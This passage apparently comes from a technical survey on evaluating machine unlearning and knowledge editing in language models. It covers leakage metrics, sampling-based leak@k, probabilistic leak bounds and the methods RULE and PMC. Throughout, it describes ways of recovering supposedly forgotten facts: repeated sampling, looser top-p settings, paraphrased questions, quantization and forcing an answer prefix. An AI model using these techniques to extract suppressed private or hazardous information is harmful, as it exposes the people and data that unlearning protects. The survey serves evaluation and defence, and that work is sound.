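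The researchers left out models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, as well as models that hadn't forgotten enough according to the score in question. These are the results for five of the twelve scores, where 1 is best:

| Score | Separates the two groups | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
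| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how little of the original answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio was best at separating models that had learned the facts from models that had not, which supports its use in TOFU, but many models that counted as unlearned by this measure relearned the facts unusually fast. ROUGE was only moderately good at separating the two groups.

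Membership tests like the one in MUSE separated the groups well but were unreliable after quantization. Fan and colleagues found that quantization can also undo apparent forgetting. On the Harry Potter books, storing an NPO model's weights in 4 bits raised its knowledge score from 2.1 to 30.3. An RMU model's score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on retained material also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so it had become worse at answering in general. On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, neither model's forgetting changed by more than a percentage point.

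The wording of the questions can also affect the results. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Tests of a model's output can reveal remaining knowledge, but they can't show that the weights no longer contain it.

Dorna and colleagues used only one small model and facts added by fine-tuning, so other scores might do better on a larger model or on knowledge from ordinary training. Fan and colleagues' check on WMDP is narrower because it compares judges with one another rather than with models whose knowledge is certain.

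Better scores still have to be combined into a verdict. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods, they averaged memorization, privacy and utility with a harmonic mean, and they included the fluency of answers about forgotten authors in utility, which TOFU had left out. For memorization, higher values mean more forgetting:

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
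| Reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Gradient difference appears to forget three times as much as a model that never learned the facts, and it ranks last because its privacy score is almost zero. SimNPO ranks first because it stays close to the reference. But the privacy score consists of four membership tests, which had the lowest combined robustness of the twelve scores. Dorna and colleagues got a very different ranking when they combined the scores another way.

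## Is one generated answer per question enough?

Many of the tests in the last few sections score one greedy answer per question, but deployed chat models normally sample. Suppose an unlearned model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.40 and an address it was meant to forget 0.30, with the rest spread over other replies that all begin differently. Greedy decoding returns "I don't know" every time, just as it would if the model had lost the address completely. A user who samples gets the address three times in ten on average, and someone who asks five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 probability of seeing it at least once.

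### How sampling brings out a suppressed answer

A forgotten answer can come out because of one early token. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked an unlearned model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The forgotten answer, from a news article, was £45.50, and they found it in two of 500 sampled answers. In those two, the model's average probability was 0.18 for the "4" after the pound sign, 0.64 for the "5" that followed and 0.86 for the final zero. The first digit was therefore the main obstacle, though two samples are weak evidence.

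How often this happens depends on the decoding settings. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the two most probable tokens have probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and all others are much less probable. Sampling at T = 0.2 still picks the second token about one time in five, but top-p sampling with p = 0.2 never picks it, because the first token's probability already exceeds 0.2. *Surprise Masking* (2026) points out that top-p can make a whole string impossible by excluding one token it needs.

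Reisizadeh and colleagues saw this pattern on TOFU. Drawing more samples hardly increased leakage when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it did increase leakage when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. In one example, they asked a model unlearned with NPO for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The worst of 128 answers was an incorrect name, "Amos Golan", at the lower top-p and the forgotten name, Moshe Ben-David, at the higher one. Developers should therefore test with the settings that users will have. Users of an open-weight model can choose those settings themselves.

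Li and colleagues, who described the squeezing effect, take the opposite view, that greedy decoding is stricter than sampling. This is true when the forgotten answer is still the top choice, because greedy decoding then gives it every time and a single sample may not. Reisizadeh and colleagues report figures, apparently for the NPO model, in which greedy answers leaked on 19% of the TOFU questions. Sampled answers leaked 62% of the time on those questions and 11% of the time on the rest. Greedy decoding was therefore stricter on the first group but missed every leak on the second. Its 19% leak rate was still close to the 20.5% average for sampled answers across all questions.

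### A bound on the next answer

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculate how large the risk of a leak could still be after a given number of samples. A tester draws n answers to one question and counts the leaks, S. The upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks is

M = the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S

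The bound holds with confidence at least 1 − α. If none of the n answers leaked, it simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n). At 99% confidence, 10 clean answers give a bound of 37%, 100 give 4.5% and 1,024 give 0.45%.

This guarantee covers one question in one wording, under the same decoding settings, and it depends on the test that decides what counts as a leak. It also applies to only one further answer. A leak rate of 0.45% still gives a 99% chance of at least one leak in 1,000 answers. If a tester calculates separate bounds for 400 questions at 99% confidence, up to four of them can be expected to be wrong.

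For graded scores such as ROUGE-L, there is a second bound on the probability that the next answer scores above a threshold x:

M(x) = share of samples above x + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, the added term is 0.047, so this bound can't fall below 4.7% even if every sample is clean. Scholten and colleagues also derive bounds on the mean and the standard deviation. For use during development, they suggest a simpler score, the sample mean plus twice the standard deviation.

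The test used the Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Judging by its greedy answers, the model seemed to have forgotten everything, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, a bound of 10% means that about 8% of the sampled answers contained the keyword. Some keywords may have appeared by chance, and the experiment had no retrained reference model for estimating how often that happens.

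In *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) also vary the input. They ask several questions with similar meanings and sample several answers to each. This covers some of the rewordings that a bound for a fixed question leaves out.

### Training the model to vary less

Scholten and colleagues also propose a training method that adds two entropy terms to an existing unlearning loss, in their case NPO:

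L = L_NPO + λ_f × (entropy on forget set) + λ_r × (entropy on retain set)

The weight λ_f is positive, so training makes the model's next-token distribution more peaked on forgotten questions, the reverse of the flat distributions described earlier. This works only if the answer the model converges on is harmless, because a model that converged on the secret would reveal it every time. The weight λ_r is slightly negative, which encourages variety elsewhere. A further rule sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average probability for its top token exceeds 0.9.

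As λ_f grew, the answers to forgotten questions became almost identical, and their scores varied much less. Without the retain term, the model's answers to unrelated questions also became less varied. A sufficiently negative λ_r restored this variety and raised it above that of plain NPO. The effect on utility was small but not always zero. With λ_f at 1 and no retain term, utility fell from 0.503 to 0.492 when the model had to forget 20 authors, and to 0.469 when it had to forget 10.

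### leak@k: the worst of several answers

Someone who wants a secret can keep asking. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure the highest leakage score that a tester can expect among k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is the score of one sampled answer, from 0 to 1. The score can come from ROUGE, an entailment check or an LLM judge.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and take the highest score. This is right on average but noisy. The proposed estimator draws a larger number n, sorts the scores from s₁ (lowest) to s_n, and averages the maximum over every possible group of k answers:

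leak@k ≈ Σ_j (s_j − s_j−1) × [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)], with s₀ = 0

For three answers with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the three possible pairs have maxima of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so leak@2 is 0.77.

If every score is 0 or 1 and c of the n answers leak, the estimator becomes 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the same formula as pass@k for programs. With one leaking answer in ten, leak@1 is 0.1 and leak@5 is

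1 − C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252 = 0.5

If one of ten generated answers leaks, the estimated chance of a leak among five answers is 50%, because the leaking answer belongs to exactly half of the possible groups of five. If the model's true leak rate were 0.1, five new answers would include a leak only 41% of the time. The estimate from a single batch of ten can be too high or too low, but the errors average out over many batches. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question. When they repeated the procedure 25 times for one model, the standard deviation of the estimates was below 0.01 even for groups of 128 answers (k = 128).

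### Results by method

The TOFU results below are for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning 20 authors, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. An answer leaks if an entailment model classifies it as implying the forgotten answer. NPO+ENT is the entropy method, BLUR-NPO treats forgetting and retention as two nested optimisation problems, and LoUK is another recent method. PMC and RULE are explained below.

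| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
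| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

LoUK looks much better than BLUR-NPO after one answer and slightly worse after 128. Some questions must also leak often and others hardly ever. If every question had NPO's average leak rate of 0.206, leak@8 would be 0.84, but it was 0.476.

The entropy method did no better than plain NPO here. Scholten and colleagues' experiment used a different model, different training settings and the extra temperature rule, so this isn't a close replication. The absolute scores should also be read with caution, because only 29% of single answers counted as leaks even before unlearning. Either the small model had learned the authors imperfectly or the entailment check missed many correct answers.

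On the MUSE news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and scored answers by ROUGE recall:

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| SimNPO | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Gradient difference | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
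| RULE | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

After 128 answers, NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference were almost back at the level of the original model.

On WMDP, leakage from a model unlearned with RMU rose as more answers were sampled per question at high randomness. Multiple-choice scores alone can't establish this, because a model guessing randomly among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. But the same trend appeared in free-form answers graded by an LLM. The model unlearned with NPO showed no increase, and its free-form answers were mostly gibberish.

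### Adding the leaks to the forget set

To catch the rewordings that unlearning can leave behind, RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, collects leaking answers from the model itself. It starts with ordinary unlearning and then goes through three rounds:

1. The model samples answers to the forget and retain questions, on TOFU 20 and 5 per question.
2. An automatic score picks out the answers that leak, and RULE adds them to the forget set. It adds good answers to retained questions to the retain set.
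3. Unlearning continues on the enlarged sets for five epochs.

The whole procedure takes about two hours on TOFU, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

RULE appears to train on the same questions that the TOFU test uses, and to filter answers with the same entailment score, so its near-zero leakage on TOFU is less impressive than it looks. MUSE is a fairer test because GPT-4o wrote separate training questions that don't overlap with the test. Starting from BLUR-NPO, RULE lowered leak@128 on MUSE from 0.79 to 0.68, but leak@1 rose slightly and the score on retained questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

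PMC (Partial Model Collapse) also trains on the model's own samples, but it makes harmless samples more probable instead of making leaking samples less probable. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to a question whose answer the model should forget. They then select one, favouring answers that overlap least with the model's original answer, and fine-tune on it. The method doesn't need the true answer. The trained models give invented answers, gibberish or generic refusals.

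A model may still hold the forgotten information even if none of 100 sampled answers reveals it. In the same tests, a model trained to reply "I don't know" did fairly well when scored on the worst of 100 answers per question, because sampling rarely got past the refusal. When its answer had to start with the words "The answer is:", it revealed much of the forgotten information.

### What the retrained model gives away

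One MUSE question asks for the new number of a bus route to Hel in Poland, previously numbered 666. The answer to be forgotten is 669. The model retrained without the article gave a string of meaningless codes as its greedy answer, but the worst of its 64 sampled answers was "The new route number for the bus to Poland will be 669".

The same happens on a larger scale on TOFU, where the retrained model's leak@128 is 0.622. NPO's 0.745 closes slightly more than half of the gap between the original model and the retrained one, though it looks like almost total failure when compared with zero. Greedy decoding misses much of the retrained model's leakage, since only 8.3% of its greedy answers leaked, against 16.8% of its sampled ones. The MUSE results table omits the retrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the leakage there would remain after retraining.

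*Leak@k* doesn't establish why the retrained model leaks, and several explanations are possible:

- **Guessing.** The question about the bus gives the old number, and 669 is close to it. With 64 attempts, a model may simply hit on it.
- **Shared patterns.** *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a retrained Llama-3.1-8B leaked on 23.75% of direct TOFU questions, and attributes this to patterns in the data. Asked how Baku inspired an author, the model mentioned the city's history, culture and lively atmosphere, much as the forgotten answer did.
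- **Related facts in the retain set.** *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on retained data alone may bring in knowledge about the forget set.
- **Scoring errors.** If an entailment model wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200, at least one of 128 answers would count as a leak 47% of the time.

BLUR-NPO, LoUK, PMC and RULE all leak less than the retrained model at k = 128. This is an advantage for suppression, but it overshoots the reference model, and the excess suppression can itself reveal the answer. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions and picked the option to which the unlearned model gave the lowest probability. With NPO, this often identified the right answer when that probability was very small. PMC showed no such pattern. They also argue that one retrained model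 isn't a sufficient standard, because retraining is random and can produce models that behave quite differently. A fair baseline would therefore sample from several retrained models with the same settings and the same k.

### Does an edit hold from one sample to the next?

Someone testing an edit would want to know how often the new answer appears across samples and how often the old one returns. Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no evaluation of factual edits that measures both over repeated samples. In the closest example, which concerns code, Chhetri and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from each edited model. They counted solved problems but did not measure how often the old function returned.

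Two papers do look for both the new and the old answer in one generated text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) lets the model write up to 50 tokens and accepts an edit only if the text contains the new answer and not the old one, because some models start with the new answer and then revert. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) looks for both answers in one short continuation, which ordinary language models generate with greedy decoding. Neither check would detect the problem in a model whose greedy answer is always "Andy Burnham" but whose sampled answers often name Keir Starmer.

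An edited model may still produce the original answer in some samples. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the original answer could often be recovered from individual attention heads of models edited with ROME and MEMIT. The old answer can therefore persist inside an edited model, but this result doesn't show how often sampling would produce it.

Suppose an edited model names Burnham in 60% of its answers, Starmer, the outdated name, in 30%, and nobody in the rest. If ten people each ask once, three of them will get the outdated name on average. The probability that at least one of them does is 97%, but the average is a much better measure of how useful the correction is, because each wrong answer misinforms one reader. The probability of at least one failure matters more when even rare failures are dangerous, as with a correction to the maximum dose of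 a drug.

A single leaked answer can be enough to expose a secret, so the worst case matters more for secrets. How much more depends on whether the person asking can recognise the right answer. Somebody who gets 64 different phone numbers can dial them all, but may have no way to tell which of 64 medical diagnoses is true. leak@k counts both cases as full leaks. Recognition hardly matters for a copyrighted passage, since the model has reproduced the text whether or not the person recognises it.

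One answer per question can be enough to measure the average success of many edits, if the tester samples it instead of decoding greedily. With 3,000 edits and one sampled answer each, the standard error of the success rate is below one percentage point. But a success rate of 60% could mean that 60% of the edits always hold, or that every edit holds 60% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires several samples per question.
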